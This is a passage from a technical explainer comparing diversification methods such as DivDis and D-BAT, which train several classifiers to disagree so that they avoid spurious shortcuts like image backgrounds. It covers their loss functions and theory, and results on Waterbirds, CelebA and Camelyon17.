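The sum runs over all pairs of labels. p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs to which the first head gives label a and the second gives label b, p(a) is the share to which the first head gives a, and p(b) is the share to which the second gives b. Lee and colleagues estimate these shares from the predicted probabilities in each training batch.

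Suppose the unlabelled photographs are split equally among cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The formula then gives these values for three pairs of heads:

| Pair of heads | Photographs on which they agree | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two background classifiers | 100% | 0.69 |
| A background classifier and its exact reverse | 0% | 0.69 |
| A background classifier and an animal classifier | 50% | 0 |

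The middle row shows why the heads are trained to make independent predictions. A head that reverses every answer of a background classifier disagrees with it completely but still relies on the background. A penalty on agreement alone would favour this reversed head over the animal classifier. A penalty on mutual information would favour the animal classifier, because mutual information is as high for opposite predictions as for identical ones.

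A head that labels every unlabelled photograph "cow" would also have zero mutual information with any other head. L_reg discourages this by penalising differences between the proportions of labels a head assigns and the expected proportions, usually those in the labelled data. Leaving this term out lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds with complete correlation, but made no real difference on a CelebA task. The method can still work when the expected proportions are fairly inaccurate. On the standard Waterbirds data, setting one class's share to 0.1 gave a worst-group accuracy of nearly 80%.

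Neither penalty prevents a head from giving every unlabelled photograph a 50% chance of being a cow. This is hard for the head to do if the unlabelled set includes ordinary photographs of cows on grass, because it has to be confident about similar photographs in the labelled set.

Lee and colleagues tracked training on a toy problem with points in a plane. The labelled points filled two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate was enough to predict the label, while the unlabelled points filled all four. Both heads first learned roughly the same rule. After about 100 steps they diverged, and one came to use the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one.

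### A second model trained against the first

D-BAT uses separate networks and trains them in sequence. The first model gets ordinary training on the labelled data. Its weights then stay fixed while a second model minimises

loss on the labelled data + α × agreement with the first model on the unlabelled data

For two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to class 1 on an unlabelled photograph. The agreement loss is

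A = −log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models' labels would differ if each label were drawn at random from its model's probabilities. Suppose the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. If the second model also gives it 0.9, the expression is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the loss is about 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.2, the expression is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the loss is about 0.30. If the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, the expression is 0.5 whatever the second model predicts. The penalty therefore acts mainly on photographs about which the first model is confident. This is useful because models that rely on a shortcut are often confident when they are wrong.

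With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one model predicts and groups all the others as "not this class". D-BAT penalizes a third model for agreeing with either of the first two, and each later model for agreeing with any earlier one.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the models at the same time, but found it unstable. On a toy problem, simultaneous training produced two relatively simple rules, but they were more complex than the ones from sequential training, and neither was the simplest rule, which ordinary training finds. Missing the simplest rule is a drawback because nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the spurious one.

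### Why disagreement gives a bound on the error

D-BAT's loss comes from an argument about the worst case. The first model, h₁, has some error on the unlabelled photographs, but nobody can measure it without labels. Assume that at least one rule is right on both the labelled and the unlabelled data. This rule belongs to H, the set of all rules that fit the labelled data as well as possible. The error of h₁ is its disagreement with the correct rule, so it can't exceed its disagreement with whichever member of H disagrees with it most:

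error of h₁ ≤ max over h₂ in H of disagreement(h₁, h₂)

Suppose h₁ is the background classifier and the unlabelled photographs are balanced. Every rule in H gets cows on grass and camels on sand right, so it can disagree with h₁ only on the other half of the photographs. The animal classifier disagrees on all of that half, so the bound is 50%, which is also the background classifier's true error.

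Domain adaptation, the study of how models carry over from one data source to another, has a similar quantity called discrepancy. Its maximum is taken over a set that includes models that fit the labelled data badly. Pagliardini and colleagues consider only models that fit this data well, which gives a tighter bound when the two tasks are closely related. To turn this into a training method, they minimise an agreement loss instead of maximising disagreement, and they replace the strict requirement to fit the labelled data with the weighted sum above.

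The bound shows how wrong the first model, h₁, might be, but the second model could also be wrong, because the rule that disagrees most with h₁ isn't necessarily the correct one.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a very simple setting, D-BAT finds the feature its first model does not use. There are two features, C and S, and a label Y, each equal to 0 or 1. In the labelled data all three are always equal, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. If the first model uses only C, and the unlabelled data contain only examples where C and S differ, the second model that minimises D-BAT's loss uses only S.

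The proof covers the four possible inputs. To fit the labelled data, the second model must output 0 when both features are 0, and 1 when both are 1. When C is 1 and S is 0, the first model outputs 1, so the agreement loss is lowest if the second model outputs 0. When C is 0 and S is 1, the loss is lowest if the second model outputs 1. The second model's output therefore equals S in all four cases. This result depends on having only four possible inputs, because the loss then determines the second model's output on every input.

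### How models can disagree without learning the right feature

The theorem's conclusion can fail when there is a third feature. Suppose an old camera took all the labelled photographs and a new camera took all the unlabelled ones. The second model could classify by background for the old camera and do the opposite for the new one. It would then fit every labelled photograph and disagree with the background classifier on every unlabelled one, without using the animal.

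Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the labelled data apart from the unlabelled data is easier than learning another predictive feature. The difference between the two datasets then becomes a new shortcut. They also found that larger networks needed a smaller α, which they attribute to these networks learning this kind of shortcut more easily. They used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001.

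DivDis discourages two classifiers from always giving opposite labels, because such predictions have high mutual information. Pagliardini and colleagues object that this can rule out the right solution. If the unlabelled set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background give opposite labels to every photograph. Their predictions then have the highest possible mutual information, so DivDis penalises the pair it is supposed to find.

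They demonstrate this on a version of the toy problem where the only unlabelled points are in the two quadrants without labelled data. Given a first rule that uses one coordinate, maximising disagreement selects a second rule that uses the other, while minimising mutual information selects a diagonal boundary that mixes both. The objection holds for such data but not for Lee and colleagues' own version of the problem, where the unlabelled points fill all four quadrants and the two correct rules are independent. The safer loss therefore depends on the mix of unlabelled examples.

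### DivDis under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues removed all the exceptions to the shortcut from the labelled part of several datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy. In one CelebA task, the label is an open mouth and the shortcut is lipstick. In the other, the label is wavy hair and the shortcut is high cheekbones. Group DRO uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst group. Random guessing would score 33% on MultiNLI and 50% on the other tasks.

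| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, open mouth | CelebA, wavy hair | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 22.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 67.1% | 71.5% |

Group DRO can't help much here because it gives more weight to minority examples, and the labelled data has none. DivDis also had unlabelled examples without the correlation, plus 16 labels for choosing a head. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary ensemble given the same labels. On Waterbirds, a two-member ensemble scored 34.8%, and using the labels to pick its better member raised this only to 36.0%. The labels therefore account for little of the gain. They help only if one of the models has already learned to classify by the bird.

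DivDis did worse than ordinary training on the wavy-hair task. Ordinary training already scored 71.9% there, so the standard network was probably using the hair to some extent. In that case, a penalty that pushes the heads apart can make both of them worse, though Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation.

On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis classified over 75% of the images by the vehicle, while the other methods stayed near the 50% expected by chance. Heat maps of the regions behind each prediction showed one head using the digit and the other using the vehicle, even when both gave the same label. This is fairly direct evidence that the penalty can overcome simplicity bias, at least when the two features are in separate parts of the image.

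Camelyon17 is a more realistic test that uses medical images. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent (a form of self-training) and 67.7% for simple pseudo-labelling. The shortcut in this dataset is unknown, so the result shows better transfer but not which feature the chosen head stopped using.

Another medical task, detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, has a known shortcut. Many patients in the dataset already have a chest drain, which treats the condition, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. The changes are in the expected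 direction, but most of the gap between the two groups remains.

### D-BAT on shortcuts and new domains

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled data from the same distribution as the test data, and with unlabelled data from elsewhere, such as a different hospital or different object classes. The next table gives overall test accuracy for a single model. For D-BAT, this is whichever of two models had the higher validation accuracy.

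| Dataset | Ordinary, matching unlabelled data | D-BAT, matching unlabelled data | Ordinary, other unlabelled data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
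| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

The shortcut is completely correlated with the label in the first three rows. The coloured-digits dataset gives each digit its own colour, and the next two datasets pair a simple digit with a harder image. Ordinary training scored close to chance on all three, and D-BAT scored substantially higher on each when the unlabelled data matched the test data.

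In the columns for other unlabelled data, the images for the digit-and-vehicle task combined a zero or one with objects such as frogs and cats, but never a car or a truck. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, only eight points above chance. A network can disagree about frogs using features that don't help it separate cars from trucks. The drop was much smaller in the task that used clothing instead of vehicles, so disagreement on unfamiliar objects can be enough if the useful feature is easy to learn.

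D-BAT's smaller gain on Waterbirds isn't comparable with DivDis's result, because D-BAT's training data had a spurious ratio of 0.95 instead of 1 and the table gives overall accuracy, not worst-group accuracy. On Office-Home, where models trained on clip art and product pictures have to recognise everyday objects in photographs, D-BAT's gain is within the margin of error.

The fairest comparison between the methods is on Camelyon17. When both used unlabelled images from the validation hospital, DivDis scored 90.4% and D-BAT scored 88.8%. D-BAT's 93.1% came from using unlabelled images from the test hospital. The two groups trained their networks separately, so a gap of under two points doesn't show which loss is better.

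Disagreement between D-BAT's models can also show which predictions to treat with caution, though not which model is right. When the models give different labels to an unfamiliar image, their average prediction becomes less confident. After training on five CIFAR-10 classes, an ordinary ensemble often gave probabilities above 0.9 to images from unfamiliar classes, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7.

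### Disagreement without unlabelled data

A slightly earlier method needs only the labelled photographs. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, penalise models for responding to the same changes in the input. An input gradient records how much a model's score would change if each number in its input changed slightly. For two models g₁ and g₂ at a training example h, the penalty is the dot product

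δ = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

where each gradient is that of the model's highest-scoring class. Training adds this over all pairs of models and all training examples, then adds the usual classification loss.

Suppose an input has just two numbers, one for the animal and one for the ground. Two background classifiers both have the gradient (0, 1), so their penalty is 1. An animal classifier has the gradient (1, 0), so its penalty with either of them is 0. The gradients also predict what happens on nearby photographs:

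new score ≈ score on the training photograph + change in the input · gradient

Moving a cow from grass to sand changes only the background, so it changes the background classifier's score but not the animal classifier's. The two classifiers can therefore agree on every labelled photograph and still disagree on others.

The weakness is that in real inputs, many numbers carry the same information. One model could use the grass in the left half of the photograph and another the grass in the right half. Their gradients would have a dot product of zero, yet both models would rely on the background. Pagliardini and colleagues also point out that two networks can encode identical information even when their gradients are at right angles. In their test with pairs of digits, two models trained with this penalty failed to learn both features well.

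Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object from CIFAR-10. Any of the four was enough to predict the label. The next table gives the best model's accuracy for each part of the collage when the other parts are random. The last row gives upper bounds, from networks trained on collages where only the part being tested predicts the label. The DivDis results come from Lee and colleagues.

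| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 16 networks with the gradient penalty | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 96 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis with four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Only this part predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

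All 32 ordinary networks used the digit, so changing the random seed didn't help. The gradient penalty found all four features, but needed many networks to do it well. DivDis got similar results with four heads, though it also used unlabelled collages in which the four parts were unrelated.

The gradient method also performed worse on larger images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, the accuracy of their 16-network version fell to about 50% on everything except the digit. The same code had worked at the original size, so a faulty implementation probably wasn't the cause. DivDis with four heads still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, two models trained with the gradient penalty scored 33.4% on the worst group, no better than an ordinary ensemble, but that test used far fewer models than Teney and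 colleagues recommend.

The gains on photographs were modest. In one dataset, a model learned to recognise activities such as climbing on rock and was then tested on climbing on ice. With 64 models, the penalty raised the accuracy of the best one from 64.9% to 67.1%. Two simpler penalties that don't compare models reached 67.0%, so diversity may not explain the gain. Teney and colleagues also selected the best model using the test labels, so someone without those labels might not reliably pick a model that accurate from the collection.

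### Newer losses

Later work mostly changes which examples the models have to disagree on, how the loss measures disagreement, or when the training takes place.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) applies D-BAT's loss to difficult labelled examples instead of separate unlabelled data. An example gets more weight when the ensemble's loss on it is high. To save computation, each training step compares only one random pair of models, and training changes only the last two layers of each network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, averaging five of these models gave 43.0% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for an ordinary ensemble. D-BAT and DivDis, which used a different set of images as unlabelled data, did worse than the ordinary ensemble, at 37.8% and 36.3%.

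This variant is poorly suited to data in which background and label are completely correlated. The background classifier gets every labelled photograph right, so the difficult examples won't include cows on sand. They might be blurred or badly cropped photographs, and disagreement on those does little to make a model rely on the animal.

Researchers can also create the examples on which models should disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs a random 30% of the images in each batch. All the heads are trained to classify the clear images correctly and to differ on the blurred ones. The aim is to detect unfamiliar images. Blurring doesn't break the link between an animal and its background, because a blurred photo of a cow on grass still contains both.

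Like DivDis, *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) minimises mutual information between heads, but it does so to find outliers in the unlabelled data, meaning examples that belong to none of the known classes. The heads also train on pseudo-labels, so each develops its own bias. If their predictions on an example differ widely, the method treats it as an outlier. This could be harmful when the goal is to reduce reliance on shortcuts, because good heads should also differ on a cow in the desert, which is one of the most useful examples in the set.

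Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) examine the loss used to train models to disagree, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. Ideally, training would count how often two models choose different labels, but a count has no useful gradient, so every method uses a smooth substitute. They prove that two earlier substitutes can give the wrong result when there are more than two classes. One comes from Ginsberg and colleagues, who used disagreement to detect harmful changes in data. The other comes from *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), which uses disagreement to estimate a model's error without labels.

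Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of photograph makes up 4% of the labelled data and 5% of the unlabelled data. With equal weight on agreement and disagreement, the second model should disagree with the first on these photographs, because they are more common in the unlabelled data. But the loss from Ginsberg and colleagues spreads probability evenly over the other nine labels. When this loss is minimised, the first model's label gets 44% and each of the others gets about 6%, so the two models still choose the same label.

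Marchant and colleagues propose a simpler loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label. D-BAT's loss takes this form when the first model is completely certain. In the example, the label again gets 44%, but the new loss doesn't restrict how the second model divides the other 56%. If most of it goes to one label, the models disagree as intended.

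Marchant and colleagues give a proof that minimising their loss also maximises true disagreement, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The example suggests that this needs an extra condition, because if the remaining 56% happens to be spread evenly, the new loss is at its minimum but the models still agree. In practice the new loss did work better, finding the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of models and datasets. However, these experiments concern error estimates, and the three losses are equivalent on two-class problems such as cows and camels.

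*ODD* (2025) also concerns error estimates. It changes the objective so that the second model agrees more with the first where labelled and unlabelled data overlap. This would suit unlabelled images of cows on grass, where there is no reason to want the models to disagree.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies diversification while a model is already in use. Many methods for this setting update the model on incoming unlabelled images to make its predictions more confident, but the results can be unstable. In five runs that differed only in the random seed, the final models were almost equally confident, yet their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

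The method keeps several copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features, and adapts each copy separately. A penalty on similarity between the copies' predictions, weights or input gradients keeps them different. The final prediction is an average over all the copies, so nobody has to choose one. In the gradient version, the printed formula has a minus sign that would reward aligned gradients, contrary to the text, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the penalty.

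On corrupted ImageNet photographs arriving one at a time, the baseline method had a mean accuracy of 60.6% with a vision transformer. Averaging several copies raised this to 62.2%, and adding a penalty on similar predictions raised it to 63.4%. More than half of the gain therefore came from averaging. Averaging helps with noise and blur, but it would be risky with a strong shortcut, as it was on the tinted photographs.

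## Matching the unlabelled data and the architecture to the method

DivDis trains models to make independent predictions on unlabelled data, and D-BAT trains them to disagree as often as possible. Neither target is right in general, because how often the correct classifier disagrees with one that relies on the background depends on which photographs are in the unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with different mixes of unlabelled data and different networks. They looked at whether training produces a good model, and assumed that someone can then identify it.

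### The spurious ratio of the unlabelled data

The spurious ratio, r, is the accuracy that a rule using only the shortcut achieves on a dataset. One way to estimate it is to label a random sample of the unlabelled photographs and calculate the fraction that the background classifies correctly. If a trained model relies entirely on the background, its accuracy on the sample gives the same estimate. When the true ratio is near 0.5, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a sample of 100 and about 25 for a sample of 16. The labels that DivDis uses to choose a head can't be used for this estimate, because they come from photographs on which the heads disagree, where the shortcut is wrong unusually often.

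Suppose the first model uses only the background, and half the photographs show cows and half show grass. The next table gives each method's penalty if the second model is an animal classifier. The DivDis column shows the mutual information between the two models' labels. The D-BAT column shows the penalty when each model gives its chosen label a probability of 99%, since complete certainty would make some penalties infinite.

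| Spurious ratio | Photographs on which the two models agree | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.13 | 2.95 |

By comparison, the exact reverse of the background classifier, which labels every animal on grass "camel" and every animal on sand "cow", has a DivDis penalty of 0.69 and a D-BAT penalty of 0.02, whatever the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, DivDis therefore favours the animal classifier and D-BAT favours the reversed one. Pagliardini and colleagues' objection concerns a ratio of 0, where the animal classifier always disagrees with the background classifier. D-BAT favours this disagreement, while DivDis favours a model that agrees with the background classifier half the time.

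A flexible network can fit the labelled photographs and still reverse its answers elsewhere, even though the fully reversed classifier gets every labelled photograph wrong. The unlabelled cows on grass are different photographs from the labelled ones, so a network with enough capacity can memorise "cow" for each labelled photograph and output "camel" for the rest. It doesn't need to memorise them if something else distinguishes the two sets, as in the earlier example of the two cameras. A less flexible network has to compromise, and may start to get labelled photographs wrong.

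### Their first proposition

Benoit and colleagues prove the pattern for points in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The true label depends on whether x₁ is positive, and the shortcut on whether x₂ is negative. The labelled points all lie in the top-left and bottom-right quadrants, where the two rules agree. The models are straight lines through the centre, and the first model has already learned the shortcut. To compare only the penalties, Benoit and colleagues use DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other, as D-BAT does.

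Their Proposition 1 gives the second model in each case:

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled points | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The true rule | A diagonal that mixes both coordinates |
| 0.5 | The reverse of the shortcut | The true rule |

Between these ratios, DivDis-Seq's line turns steadily. Its angle from the horizontal is

90° − arctan[ (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) ]

which is 45° at a ratio of 0, about 56° at 0.25 and 90°, the true rule, at 0.5. On points spread evenly over the square, these lines have accuracies of 75%, 83% and 100%.

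D-BAT's solution changes more abruptly in the proof, because a single unlabelled point on which two completely certain models agree makes the penalty infinite. As soon as the unlabelled points spread into the labelled quadrants, the best second model is the reverse of the shortcut, even though it gets every labelled point wrong. In experiments with less certain models, the line turned gradually. Small neural networks behaved similarly to the straight lines, and D-BAT made them misclassify labelled points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5.

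### Results on images

Benoit and colleagues then varied the ratio on MNIST-CIFAR by changing how often a zero appeared with a car in the unlabelled images. The test images had no link between digit and vehicle. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other ratios. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance because the unlabelled images no longer contained exceptions to the shortcut. Choosing the best penalty weight for each ratio didn't change the pattern.

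The differences were much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but only by one or two points. On these faces, collecting some exceptions mattered more than getting their exact share right, since having none lowered scores by ten points or more, much as skewed unlabelled faces hurt co-training.

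Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the comparison on six datasets at ratios from 0 to 0.9. Averaged over the datasets, DivDis again did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 0. They also prove that DivDis's best ratio depends on the balance of the classes. Let p be the share of unlabelled photographs that show cows and q the share that show grass. The animal and the background are independent only when the ratio is

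pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is 0.5 for balanced data, but 0.68 if 80% of the photographs show cows and 80% show grass.

Class balance may explain why DivDis-Seq did so well on CelebA at a ratio of 0. Blond men are rare, so dark-haired women make up 98% of the exceptions in Daniels and colleagues' version of the dataset. On an unlabelled set containing only exceptions, the correct hair classifier and a gender classifier would disagree on every face, but their mutual information would be only about 0.10, compared with 0.69 if the exceptions were balanced. If the faces that Benoit and colleagues used were similarly unbalanced, DivDis would have penalised the correct classifier only slightly.

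D-BAT also needs a first model that relies only on the shortcut. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT did poorly on datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, which they attribute to the first model blending the two. Training a second model to disagree with that blend doesn't isolate either feature. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, they trained the first model on background labels instead of bird labels. This raised the average accuracy of D-BAT's bird classifier from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%.

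### Many different models can all be wrong

Training more models may not produce one that finds the right rule, because so many classifiers fit the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their aim as spreading an ensemble over the whole space of these classifiers. For a fully flexible network, that space contains 2ᴺ distinguishable classifiers when there are N unlabelled photographs.

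Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that 2N − 1 classifiers can all differ from one another on at least half the photographs without any of them beating chance. Here is such a set for four photographs:

| Classifier | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Number correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | Cow | Cow | Camel | Camel | 4 |
| A | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow | 2 |
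| B | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel | 2 |
| C | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel | 2 |
| D | Camel | Cow | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| E | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow | 2 |
| F | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel | 2 |
| G | Camel | Camel | Cow | Cow | 0 |

Any two of the seven classifiers agree on at most two photographs, which meets a demanding standard of diversity, but the best of them gets only half the photographs right. The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of binary strings in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these differences, so one string can always be turned into the true labels, and the others are then the bad classifiers' predictions. The construction exists only for some numbers of photographs, including every power of two, so 1,024 photographs allow 2,047 such classifiers.

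The proposition rules out a guarantee from diversity alone, but it doesn't show that training would find these classifiers, most of which would look arbitrary to a person. If two models are usually enough in practice, the network itself must favour useful rules over the many useless ones. This inductive bias comes from the network's architecture, its pretraining and the way it is trained.

Benoit and colleagues tested this with an agreement score. They label data by a rule, train two copies of a network on that data from different random starts, and count how often the copies agree on new images. A high score means that the network tends to learn the rule consistently. The next table gives scores on Waterbirds for the true rule, random labels on the new images, and the rules that diversification found.

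| Rule | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Both methods found rules that suit the network about as well as the true rule does, so the penalty didn't make the models learn arbitrary labellings. But without pretraining, these rules had very low accuracy on the worst group. Pretraining hardly changed the agreement scores but greatly raised accuracy, presumably because features learned from ImageNet make a bird's appearance easier to use.

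### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, six of which are shown in the table. All the pretrained models were pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet50 is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways to pretrain without labels. Here MoCo-v2 is used with a ResNet50, and MAE and DINO with a ViT. The Waterbirds columns give worst-group accuracy under complete correlation, and the Office-Home columns give average accuracy.

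| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
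| ResNet50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

On Waterbirds, the gap between the best and second-best combination was 10.5 points for D-BAT and 21.1 for DivDis. On Office-Home, the gap was 17.3 points for D-BAT and 14.8 for DivDis. The best combination used a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and a ViT on Office-Home, both with labelled pretraining.

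The choice of network matters for different reasons on the two datasets. On Office-Home, D-BAT never changed ordinary accuracy by more than about six points, so most of the variation comes from how well each network recognises household objects without it. On Waterbirds, the network affects how much D-BAT's penalty helps. D-BAT raised the MAE network's worst-group accuracy from 11.9% to 55.5%, but did almost nothing for MoCo-v2, which had the best result with ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a network.

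ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well a network would do either. The MAE network was the most accurate of the ten on ImageNet but did not come first in any of the four comparisons. The DINO network ranked third on ImageNet but failed with DivDis on both datasets.

### More than two models

Benoit and colleagues next tested whether extra models could make up for a second-best network. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each set, again with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

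| Dataset and method | Two models | Three | Four | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, D-BAT with a ViT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis with MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT with MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis with ResNet50 | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

D-BAT's figures can't fall when it adds a model, because it keeps the earlier ones. On Waterbirds, its third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, well below the second. DivDis became less accurate when it used many more heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training optimises the penalty poorly when the penalty is averaged over so many pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one near-identical pair has little effect on the average. They suggest penalising the worst pair instead.

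Two models may not always be enough, despite these flat results. Waterbirds has one obvious shortcut, so there is no obvious feature left for a third model to learn. On the collages of four small images, where four features each predict the label, DivDis with four heads learned something about all of them. More models are worth trying when there may be several shortcuts, but they do little to make up for an unsuitable network.

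### When new unlabelled data reverse the result

The best network for one unlabelled dataset may be the worst for another, even when the labelled data stay the same. Benoit and colleagues constructed an example by training a ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with D-BAT. The MLP lacks the convolutions that help a ResNet detect local patterns.

1. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. The task is to tell which group an image belongs to.
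2. They took two artificial ways of labelling the same images, one that an MLP learns especially readily and one that a ResNet18 does. These act as each network's own shortcut.
3. As labelled data, they used about 12,000 images on which both shortcuts match the true label. Ordinary training then leads each network to its own shortcut.
4. They made two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images. In one, the MLP's shortcut is always wrong and the ResNet18's is right half the time. In the other, these roles are swapped.

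| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet18's right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut always wrong, MLP's right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The table gives accuracy on new images with the same mix as the unlabelled ones. Each network did well when its own shortcut had a ratio of 0, which is the best ratio for D-BAT, and did little better than chance when that ratio was 0.5. When Benoit and colleagues shifted gradually from one unlabelled set to the other, the advantage shifted with it from one network to the other. A ViT and a ResNet18 showed a weaker form of the same reversal. With one unlabelled set, the ViT scored 76.4% and the ResNet18 58.1%; with the other, the ResNet18 scored 79.0% and the ViT 68.1%.

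A dataset therefore has a separate spurious ratio for each shortcut, and the relevant one is for the shortcut that the first model learned. Measuring how often grass appears with cows is useful only if the model uses the grass. The first model's accuracy on a small random sample is a safer measure, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut.

The case is deliberately artificial, and the high scores are weaker evidence than they look because the winning network's shortcut gives the wrong class for every test image. A network could also score highly by memorising the labelled images and reversing its shortcut on all others, without learning the true classes. The experiment shows that the unlabelled data can change which network does best on such a test, but that network might do worse on images where its shortcut is right.

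### Adapting the penalty to the data

Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two penalties according to an estimate of the ratio, using different architectures and pretraining for different models, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio.

A weighted sum of the DivDis and D-BAT penalties could work for some ratios. With balanced classes, DivDis's penalty is lowest when two models agree on half the photographs, and D-BAT's is lowest when they never agree. The weights therefore determine where between these two points the sum is lowest, but they cannot move it above half. This is a serious limit because cows in ordinary photographs probably stand on grass more often than on sand, which puts the ratio above 0.5.

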